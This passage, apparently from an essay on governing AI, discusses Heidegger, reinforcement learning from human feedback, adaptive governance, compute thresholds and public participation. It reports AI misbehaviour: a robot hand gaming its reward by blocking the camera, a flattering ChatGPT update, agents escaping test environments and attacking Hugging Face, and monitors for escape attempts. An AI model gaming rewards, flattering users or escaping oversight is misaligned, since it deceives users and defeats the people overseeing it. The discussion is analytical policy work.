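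Regulators also prefer things they can count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, have a similar appeal. Once a score matters, companies work to raise it, and people pay less attention to effects that nobody knows how to score. For example, people who ask a chatbot about everything might stop forming their own opinions.

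AI companies increasingly use AI models to watch other AI models, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. This is probably the best example for Heidegger's argument that managing technology deepens its hold. When OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, it responded by running more AI to monitor them, and somebody now has to check the monitors. Still, one monitor might catch 99% of escape attempts and another only half. Heidegger would see the same outlook in both, but anyone whose computers the agents might attack has good reason to care which one OpenAI uses.

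Some rules don't fit Heidegger's description at all. The AI Act bans certain ratings of people's social behaviour, however efficient they might be. A follower of Heidegger could point out that officials will enforce the ban with paperwork and inspections, but legislators adopted it because they thought there were things nobody should do to people. If adopting such a ban counts as managing technology, then managing technology can include refusing to treat people as resources.

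### Training on human feedback

Heidegger's claim could be true even if every safety measure worked. Other critics make the empirical claim that attempts to make AI safer have made it more dangerous, a version of Hirschman's perversity thesis. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, partly because a system with a badly written goal might do something harmful. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

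The method has two main stages. First, a program called a reward model learns to give each result a score that predicts people's choices. If results A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a standard formula gives the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73%. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the AI to get higher scores, which rewards it for whatever people approve of, including things that only look good. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

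OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow users' instructions. In 2022 the company reported that evaluators preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks restricted to the information provided, models trained on feedback gave made-up information about half as often. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, released that November, and its rivals hurried to release their own chatbots.

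A technique that began partly as safety research therefore helped to create a very popular product and probably intensified the race between companies. Whether it backfired is much harder to say, because the answer may depend on whether the benefits are counted as well as the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that feedback reduces harmful answers from 10 in every thousand to 2, but makes chatbots so useful that people ask ten times as many questions. People who would have asked 1,000 questions, and received 10 harmful answers and 990 harmless ones, now ask 10,000 and receive 20 harmful answers and 9,980 harmless ones.

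A fair test should also consider what would have happened without the method. In a 2023 essay, Christiano argued that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially, and that other researchers would have developed feedback training anyway. He also thought that holding feedback training back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more abrupt. He was defending his own work, and OpenAI's evaluators did prefer models trained on feedback to models trained only to imitate. But nobody has shown that AI would be safer today if he had worked on something else. There is fairly good evidence that feedback training sped up the commercial use of AI, but only weak evidence that it made the outcome worse.

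Heidegger would instead have complained that the method turns human judgement into a number for a machine to maximise. An episode from April 2025 partly supports him. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. However, users noticed the flattery at once and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so in this case people could still tell approval from quality, and managing the technology worked.

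### Releasement

In his 1955 speech Heidegger recommended an attitude he called *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as *releasement*. German mystics such as Meister Eckhart had used the word for letting go of the world and giving oneself to God. Heidegger used it for saying both yes and no to technical devices, by using them while remaining free to put them down at any time. He considered it foolish to attack technology blindly, since everyone depends on it. He also asked people to stay open to what he called the mystery, which roughly involves accepting that they do not yet understand what the spread of technology means.

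Thomson (2000) writes in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* that the Amish, a North American Christian community known for its caution about machines, may come close to this ideal. He says they leave mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt time together. They sometimes live with a new device for years before deciding whether it brings the community together or pulls it apart. They have accepted high-tech electric barbecues but not cars.

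In his 2025 book, Thomson applies releasement to AI. If students see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, it is rational for them to have a chatbot write their essays. He thinks teaching them that education develops their abilities would remove the reason to cheat. That seems too hopeful, because even students who love a subject may cheat to meet a deadline. But he is right that software for catching cheats won't change what students think education is for.

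He also expects AI to write stories to order in the style of a reader's favourite authors. The stories might be 70% as good as the real thing, and he fears that readers will settle for them. This fear relies partly on his belief that AI will remain far below the best human writers, which he supports with some terrible jokes by GPT-4. AI has improved a lot since then. His other argument would hold even if the stories were excellent. Readers who order their own stories get what they already like, whereas in a library they may find a book they would never have thought to ask for.

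Thomson doesn't want people to give up AI. He thinks they can use a chatbot to explore and criticise ideas, much as astronomers use a telescope to see what they would otherwise miss.

### Whether releasement can guide a government

Releasement is easier for a person to practise than for an institution to adopt as a policy. Some philosophers have tried to turn it into questions that an institution can ask before it adopts an AI system, such as whether the system leaves room for human judgement and whether it would be better not to use it. A hospital might then accept software that helps doctors read scans but refuse software that decides alone who gets treatment. These questions are good, but they do not settle the hard cases. If the software that decides alone would make better decisions than tired doctors and save 50 lives a year, releasement offers no way to weigh those lives against the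 loss of human judgement, and Heidegger might well have objected to weighing them at all.

However, a rule could put into practice the idea that people should be able to let go of a device. A ministry could require every office that uses AI to work without it for one week a year. The staff would keep their skills, and the ministry would find out where it had become too dependent. Such a rule is also a form of management, which is a problem for Heidegger's defenders. If it counts as releasement, some management loosens technology's hold, and premise 5 is false as a general claim. If it doesn't count, releasement is advice for individuals, and a government that wants to limit its dependence on AI will need another approach.

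Critics also say that releasement invites passivity. Herbert Marcuse, who studied with Heidegger from 1928 to 1932, later accused him of losing faith in people's ability to direct their own lives. Thomson reports that Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied with Marcuse, once described releasement as "resignation and passivity". Feenberg wants the public to help decide how engineers design technology.

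Some of Heidegger's own words support the charge. In his lecture, he says that human activity "can never directly counter this danger", although reflection can help. In a 1966 interview, which Der Spiegel published just after his death in 1976, he said that "only a god can save us". He also said he was not convinced that democracy was the right political system for the technological age, which is especially troubling because he had publicly supported Hitler in 1933.

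Thomson replies that Heidegger never excused people from dealing with problems they can solve. He thinks Heidegger wanted to free people from the belief that control is the only meaningful response to technology, because that belief leads to despair whenever control fails. This is a reasonable position, and Thomson also thinks Heidegger's view of democracy was too negative. The Amish are not passive either, but their practice of watching what a device does to their community and then deciding whether to allow it looks a lot like anticipatory governance.

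### Whether technology is one thing

Heidegger sometimes wrote as if the differences between technologies hardly mattered. In a 1949 lecture in Bremen, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. An outlook that treats mechanised farming and mass murder as essentially alike is a poor guide to what people should prevent.

Feenberg argues that Heidegger overlooked the choices engineers and managers make when they design a technology, and so mistook the results for destiny. He makes a related criticism of the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Albert Borgmann in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*. On Feenberg's view, a company that uses AI to help its nurses and one that uses it to replace them have chosen different technologies, even if both bought the same model.

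The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek prefers to study technologies one at a time. In his work on ultrasound in pregnancy, he found that a scan makes the fetus look like a separate person by showing it apart from the mother's body. Doctors can also use the scan to look for signs of disease, which makes the fetus a possible patient and may force the parents to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The scan can therefore both strengthen parents' attachment to the fetus and give them a reason to consider abortion. Nobody could predict these effects from the general idea that modern people treat everything as a resource.

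Thomson defends Heidegger in *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?*. He argues that Heidegger used "the essence of technology" to mean how things appear to people in a given historical period, which can change, and that this view does not require anyone to reject technology as a whole. Thomson concedes that Heidegger judged some particular technologies badly, but Feenberg argues in *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* that these bad judgements came from Heidegger's general theory. Feenberg also says in *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000) that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work, though he keeps part of it for studying how people use technology in daily life.

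Heidegger's defenders can accept everything Verbeek found. Ultrasound and chatbots may affect people in different ways and still both belong to a period in which people value whatever they can measure and improve. But if the same outlook lies behind every modern technology, a legislature cannot use it to decide which technologies to restrict. Legislators deciding whether to license AI developers would still need evidence about the effects of licensing.

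## Adaptive governance and the speed of correction

A legislature that lacks evidence about AI can still write rules that are easy to change when the evidence arrives. In *adaptive governance*, officials decide beforehand what they will monitor, which results will make them act, and what they will do then. Collingridge, whose dilemma is the basis for the claim that control comes too early or too late, recommended something similar. Since people were bound to make mistakes with new technology, he wanted them to choose options where the harm from a mistake would be tolerable.

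### Choices that are cheap to get wrong

Collingridge agreed with Popper that no one can prove a decision right before making it. In decisions under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability, as insurers do. Collingridge thought people usually choose new technologies in *ignorance*, unable even to list the possible outcomes. They therefore cannot work out which option has the best average result, but they can choose one whose faults would be easy to correct.

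According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), people should be able to discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", the mistake should do little damage in the meantime, and undoing it should not cost much. Collingridge equated this with choosing systems that are easy to control, or keeping one's options open. His more practical advice, as listed by Genus and Stirling, includes preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, since people lose less by abandoning them. He also favoured technologies that are *insensitive to error*, which work nearly as well when people have chosen wrongly.

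Collingridge warned of a "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage of electricity assume that demand will grow, and build large power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast seems to have been right. Companies that build data centres in case demand for AI grows could produce the same effect.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, and Croy thinks this undermines the advice to stay flexible. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution. A developer can't spend its whole budget on finding and correcting errors, and it can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how serious the errors will be, and they may turn out to be trivial. Croy adds that people in a hurry, such as those looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose a less flexible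 approach.

Suppose a ministry could replace all the staff in one office with an AI system. This would save £10 million if the system worked and lose £50 million if it failed and the ministry had to rehire everyone. If the ministry instead kept enough staff to take over, it would save £6 million if the system worked and lose £5 million if it failed. If the chance of failure is p, the first plan is worth 10 − 60p on average and the second 6 − 11p, in millions of pounds, so the second is better whenever p is above about 8%. Croy is right that the ministry needs a forecast, but a very rough estimate of p is enough, and the ministry doesn't have to know how or when the system might fail.

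Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He thinks that when people know little about a technology, they should develop several versions of it and make sure that some are easy to correct.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes. He used *anticipation* to mean predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and *resilience* to mean the ability to cope with dangers, including unexpected ones, once they appear and to recover in better shape.

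He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but that the choice depended on how well people can predict a danger and how well they know what to do about it. If they can predict it and know how to respond, as with measles, he recommended anticipation. If neither is true, he recommended resilience, and if only one is true, mostly resilience with some anticipation.

Wildavsky believed that many of the most serious dangers come as surprises, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*. (The institute is a think tank that campaigns against regulation, and his work supports its position.) Money that a government spends on preventing a danger that never arrives can't be spent on one that does, whereas wealth, doctors and spare capacity help against almost any danger. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, describes the analogy he drew with the ecologist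 C. S. Holling's finding that populations in harsh, variable climates withstood extremes better than those in mild, stable ones.

The analogy is also uncomfortable, because an insect population counts as resilient if enough insects survive to breed, even when most of them die, and people want more than that from their governments. Wildavsky accepted that a society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and for AI this exception matters as much as the rule. Banks and email providers can adapt after the first frauds if criminals use AI to write convincing emails. But if an AI could help someone make a pandemic virus, waiting to learn from the first case would be a terrible plan, however hard the danger was to predict.

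### The Thames flood plan

Lodge (2009) points out that governments facing natural hazards need both strategies, because they must decide how strong to make their defences and how to deal with the aftermath of a disaster. Flood engineers have since worked out how to make the defences themselves adaptable.

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first work out when each possible measure would stop being adequate, in terms of conditions rather than dates. A sea wall might be adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and planners can work this out without knowing whether that will happen by 2060 or by 2100. They then draw a branching map of the measures, which shows what they could switch to when each one fails and which early choices would rule out later ones. Finally they choose *signposts*, the measurements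 they will watch, and *triggers*, the values at which they will begin the next step.

England's Environment Agency had already used much the same approach for London. The Thames Barrier, which closes to keep storm surges out of the city, began operating in 1982, almost 30 years after the flood that prompted it. A replacement could also take decades, so the agency can't wait until water comes over the top. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan, which the government approved in 2012, assumed that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres this century but could be adapted to a rise of 2.7 metres. The agency watches ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes. The options it has prepared range from raising the existing walls to building a new barrier, and planners keep land free for them.

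When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It has until about 2040 to decide how to replace or improve the Barrier itself. So the agency has changed its plan without starting again, but it has not yet made the largest and most expensive decision.

A trigger has to allow for the time the next step takes. If a wall fails at 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, a new one takes 20 years to build, and the sea rises half a centimetre a year, work has to begin at 40 centimetres, because the sea will rise another 10 during construction. If the sea rises twice as fast, work has to begin at 30. Planners also have to interpret the signposts with care. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter, but mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river.

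### Thresholds, safety cases and staged release

AI companies have adopted similar methods, using tests of what a model can do instead of measurements of sea level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", the level OpenAI thought Astra might have reached in August 2026, the company also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a threshold. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and rates it Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security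 incident* (2026).

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for an AI training run, a developer might argue that the model lacks the skill to escape, or that it would fail if it tried, and support each claim with test results. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence becomes a reason to wait. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of ability and nobody can yet argue for their safety as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft.

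In *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a few users first and to more people as the developer learns more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages, and a model and its safeguards have to pass a review before moving to the next one. The table is based on EconoTimes' summary.

| Stage | The model's access | What OpenAI examines |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet during training | Whether teams of its own models can get through the barriers |
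| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors notice unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and testing by outsiders |

If the system that monitors research models stops working, the models' output stops too. Train brakes that clamp on when they lose air pressure work the same way.

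OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring. This is adaptive governance working as it should, though it was fortunate that the failures appeared while few people had access.

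Governments can also use *sunset clauses*, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This gives legislators a reason to review the law, though they may not review it carefully. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause can also leave companies with no rule at all when a safety rule expires. For dangerous technologies, it may be better to make the permission expire instead. European regulators approve some medicines on incomplete evidence for one year, after which the company has to have applied for renewal to keep the approval. A licence for an AI model could work the same way.

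Officials might learn from a regulatory sandbox such as Norway's that a hiring tool is biased, but not what happens to the labour market when every employer uses such a tool.

### Why limits on training compute go out of date

The easiest trigger to check is the amount of computing a company uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law sets one at 10^26. A company can estimate this number before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable every year.

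Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, if a model needed 10^25 operations in 2024, an equally capable one would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the European threshold. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier also keeps moving, so a fixed threshold comes to cover many ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Regulators could therefore supervise more harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

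Reasoning models exposed another weakness of thresholds. These models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining and to running for longer on hard questions. Ball says that many thresholds written before they appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly among the best models available.

Falling prices add to the problem. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

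These are prices for running a finished model, so they don't show how much training a dangerous ability requires. Companies may also be selling at a loss. The prices still matter because a developer can get more out of a modest model by running it for longer on each problem or by running many copies, and neither counts towards a limit on training. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest at first, by about two thirds in three months. A government that relied on high costs to keep a dangerous ability away from most people would therefore lose that protection fastest when the ability was new.

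Legislators can plan for this. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold without a new law, and to apply the extra duties to a model that falls below it. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly than models do. The rules could also then cover everything a company builds, including models that only its own staff use. That seems sensible for the few largest developers, but someone would have to decide which companies the rules cover, and a small company might eventually train a dangerous model cheaply.

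OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that the European and Californian laws define partly by compute, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those legal thresholds. A regulator could similarly separate the two kinds of trigger, using training compute to decide which models to test first and the test results to decide what safeguards they need.

### How fast correction has to be

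Suppose some measured ability of AI doubles every D months. If people take L months to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect, the ability will meanwhile grow by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table applies this to several corrections of different speeds.

| Correction | L | Growth if D = 12 | Growth if D = 6 | Growth if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 9.5-fold | about 90-fold | about 8,200-fold |
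| The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| A three-month review | 3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| A two-week pause | half a month | 1.03-fold | 1.06-fold | 1.12-fold |

Six months is a reasonable figure for D. In 2025 METR found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If anything, 39 months understates the EU's delay, since many of the Act's duties begin long after it entered into force. For stand-alone high-risk systems, almost 80 months will pass between the proposal and the date the duties apply, enough for more than 9,000-fold growth at D = 6.

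None of these numbers measures harm. An agent that can work for 90 times as long will not necessarily do 90 times as much damage, because damage also depends on what people use it for and how well others defend themselves. Even 1.4-fold growth could be dangerous, since a slightly better model may be the first that can break into a power grid.

A regulator can use the same formula to decide where to set a trigger. If models become dangerous at ability X, the correction has to begin when they reach X divided by 2^(L/D). With D at six months, a regulator who needs three months to act can wait until models reach about 71% of the dangerous level. One who needs eight months has to begin at 40%, and one who needs 39 months at about 1%. At 1% there would be very little evidence of a problem, and few politicians would support a strict rule. Acting faster therefore greatly reduces Collingridge's dilemma,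 which a slow regulator faces in full.

If progress accelerates, D will shrink. In the fastest case of the growth model, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, software would improve about 10,000-fold in 39 months instead of 90-fold. During a three-month review, software would at first improve about 1.4-fold, as before, but after the tenth doubling it would improve about 4.5-fold. A regulator who set triggers by the old value of D would then act too late.

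A law could tie reviews to AI progress instead of the calendar. For example, it could require a review whenever the best models gain five points on a capability index, so that reviews come more often when progress speeds up. Each review would still take time, however, and the reviewers might need more staff just as companies began competing hardest for the same experts.

Automation can also shorten L, as OpenAI's system for halting jobs does. Stopping a system gives people time to find the fault, but they still have to find it themselves.

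### What else correction needs

Even a fast regulator can only correct errors that somebody notices. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a known pollutant. They have struggled when the cause of the harm was new, even if the technology was old. Cars had been common for decades before a scientist worked out in the 1950s how their exhaust produced smog over Los Angeles. An AI system that leaks medical records does harm in a familiar way, but if long conversations with chatbots slowly changed how people form beliefs, researchers might need years to establish it.

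Outsiders can help find errors that a company overlooks or would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish. How much the public learns will depend on how strictly OpenAI applies the publication rules.

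To correct an error, a society must also survive it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up. Estimated deaths in the United States from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The tighter controls came too late for the people who had already died, but American society survived to adopt them. According to the article, catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Trial and error is therefore the wrong method for any AI failure that could kill or disempower most of humanity.

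Some errors are survivable but impossible to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but others may soon have a similar one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. If the same is true of a dangerous ability, withdrawing the first model that has it gives everyone else about a year to prepare, and a law that takes 39 months will take effect after the ability has reached people's home computers.

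Finally, correction requires someone with the authority to act. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions and seems to use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. Courts may provide authority from outside. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from test environments, and is seeking a court order for safeguards.

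Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has expertise but limited power over their developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, but says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on them. The institute could notice a serious problem within days and still depend on a company's goodwill to fix it.

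### Whether to wait for evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They also think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They therefore recommend policies that would help in many different futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against hacking. For example, a bank or an email provider can block a fraudulent message whether or not the model that wrote it was safe.

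Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such policies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since many people would depend on a few models that could all fail in the same way.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a government that demands strong evidence of harm before it regulates may wait for evidence it has no power to collect. AI companies control much of the relevant information and influence which questions researchers study. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

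The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They differ over how much governments should restrict AI before the reports come in, which depends largely on how soon AI's most serious effects appear. If they take decades, a regulator can accept an L of three years.

The events of 2026 count somewhat against relying on slow adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so it made no difference how quickly hospitals or banks were adopting AI. The AI Security Institute also says risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the attack was the kind of incident a resilient society can survive and learn from, and that it led to better controls.

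Rules that produce evidence look like the best place to start. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, legislators can repeal these rules and lose little. If they are wrong, governments will already have the inspectors, reporting systems and legal access that take years to build. But incident reports can't protect against a first incident that nobody survives. For such dangers, governments would have to act on arguments and indirect evidence, much as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

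### Whether choosing a trigger is already anticipation

An adaptive plan needs some foresight to begin. The Environment Agency watches the sea level because it expects high water to be the problem, and OpenAI tests models for hacking ability because somebody imagined that AI might learn to hack. In its advice on thresholds, the British government says that they help companies prepare for dangers before they occur. Anyone who thinks foresight is hopeless therefore can't recommend adaptive governance as a way to do without it.

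The foresight may also be poor. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. By August 2026 it considered that version obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI had chosen the right danger to watch but still had to rewrite the rules. Setting a trigger's level can be harder than choosing what to measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that when OpenAI proposed shared limits for the whole industry in November, it did not say where the first one should be or how a company would pass it.

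Adaptive governance requires less forecasting than a fixed rule does. Officials have to guess which dangers to watch and roughly how fast they could grow, but they don't need to know what year the dangers will arrive. This helps because AI forecasts have been much more accurate about abilities than about dates. Officials can also prepare for dangers nobody has guessed by requiring companies to report anything a model does that its developers did not expect.

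Wildavsky would probably worry about the staff that triggers require. Every trigger needs people to run the tests and respond to the results. A regulator who set several triggers for each of the 38 risks on the OECD's list would be back to trying to predict everything. An agency with 20 inspectors might do better to watch five dangers closely and keep half its staff free for surprises than to watch fifty and have nobody left to respond when a trigger is met.

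## Participatory governance and who decides

An agency that can monitor only five dangers has to choose which five. Its engineers might pick hacking and pandemic viruses, while teachers might pick how chatbots affect children learning to write. *Participatory governance* means that the people a technology affects take part in such choices. Public engagement has been part of anticipatory governance from the start, but Guston's 2008 citizens' forum had no power over policy, so it could not show whether ordinary people can influence what companies build.

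### Three reasons to involve the public

Affected people often know things that experts miss. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive rain fell on the Cumbrian hills in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because scientists assumed that the soil would soon bind the radioactive caesium, as clay does. But much of the Cumbrian upland is peat, which doesn't bind caesium well, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that farmers had spotted a flaw in one of the scientists' experiments, which kept hill sheep in small pens. Hill sheep lose condition when penned, so the results would mean little. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

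People may also have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even when they have no knowledge to add. If planners could predict perfectly what a motorway would do to a village, most people would still think they should consult the villagers.

Finally, outsiders can suggest designs that insiders do not consider. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists objected to drug trials that gave dying people placebos and excluded anyone taking other medicines. They learned enough of the science to argue with the researchers, who changed how they ran some of the trials. Doppelt's *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* describes how trials that had served only to produce medical knowledge also became a form of care.

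Each reason for participation calls for a different process. A few interviews may be enough to collect what sheep farmers know. If the farmers have a right to a say, their decision has to bind someone in power. People can propose a different design only if they are involved before the engineers have settled on one.

### Humility about prediction

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, built a theory of participation on the limits of foresight. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) complains that governments have put most of their effort into "technologies of hubris", her term for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. These methods make people overconfident because they concentrate on what is already known. They also shut out anyone who cannot argue in the experts' terms, and experts rarely revise their starting assumptions. Toxicologists,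 for example, became very good at testing chemicals one at a time, although people encounter many together.

Jasanoff wants "technologies of humility" to complement these methods. She suggests four topics for experts and citizens to discuss, each with a simple question. The table applies them to an invented case in which a local council gives chatbots to lonely pensioners.

| Focus | Question | In the invented case |
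|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | Does the council want to provide company, or to pay for fewer visits by carers? |
| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | What happens to a pensioner with dementia who takes the chatbot for a relative? |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who keeps the money that the council saves? |
| Learning | How can we know? | If pensioners report less loneliness, who decides what caused the change? |

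Jasanoff points out that even when everyone can see that a policy has failed, those in power and those they have excluded may blame different causes. This is awkward for adaptive governance, which assumes that people will agree on what a result means. Officials can use a trigger to decide when to act, but they may still disagree about what went wrong.

Her best example of public influence is a campaign that no government organised. In 1998 a cotton seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Rumours spread that Monsanto, a much larger company, would acquire it. A small activist group named the technique the "Terminator", found powerful allies and forced Monsanto to back down while the product was still years from the market. So people without expert status can foresee a harm and stop a particular technology early, at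 least when farmers have other seed to plant.

Jasanoff accepts that participation may not help, because people may lack the knowledge or money to use their opportunities, or may get them too late. She also reports that openness often makes a controversy worse, because each side uses the new information to attack the other's position. She thinks discussion of her four questions would go better, but she offers little evidence for this and says the force of her proposals is untested.

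### Designs that people reopened

Andrew Feenberg thought Heidegger overlooked the choices engineers make, and his own theory is more political. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he argues that the social values behind those choices disappear into what he calls the *technical code*, the standards a thing must meet to count as a proper example of its kind.

American steamboats often blew up in the early nineteenth century because their boilers were old or their crews ran them too hard. After several deadly explosions in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to make steamboats safer. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society, sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837. But boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and the owners took growing passenger numbers as a sign that people accepted the risk. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, by which time 5,000 people had died. Once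 the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, which are now considered essential, the accident rate fell sharply.

This is good evidence that a design people take for a technical necessity may be a political choice. It is weaker evidence for participation, since experts wrote the recommendations and the public's role was mostly to vote. It also gives little reason to expect quick action. Engineers in 1837 knew how to make a safer boiler, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably safe.

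Feenberg's example of child labour bears more directly on the argument that competition leaves no choice. When the British Parliament debated factory hours in 1844, Sir James Graham warned that shorter hours for women and children would be "fatal" in the "close race of competition" with foreign manufacturers. Parliament eventually restricted child labour anyway. Factory work became more intensive, children went to school, and manufacturers came to rely on the skills they learned there. Graham's warning was wrong, although Britain, as the leading industrial power, could take the risk more safely than most countries.

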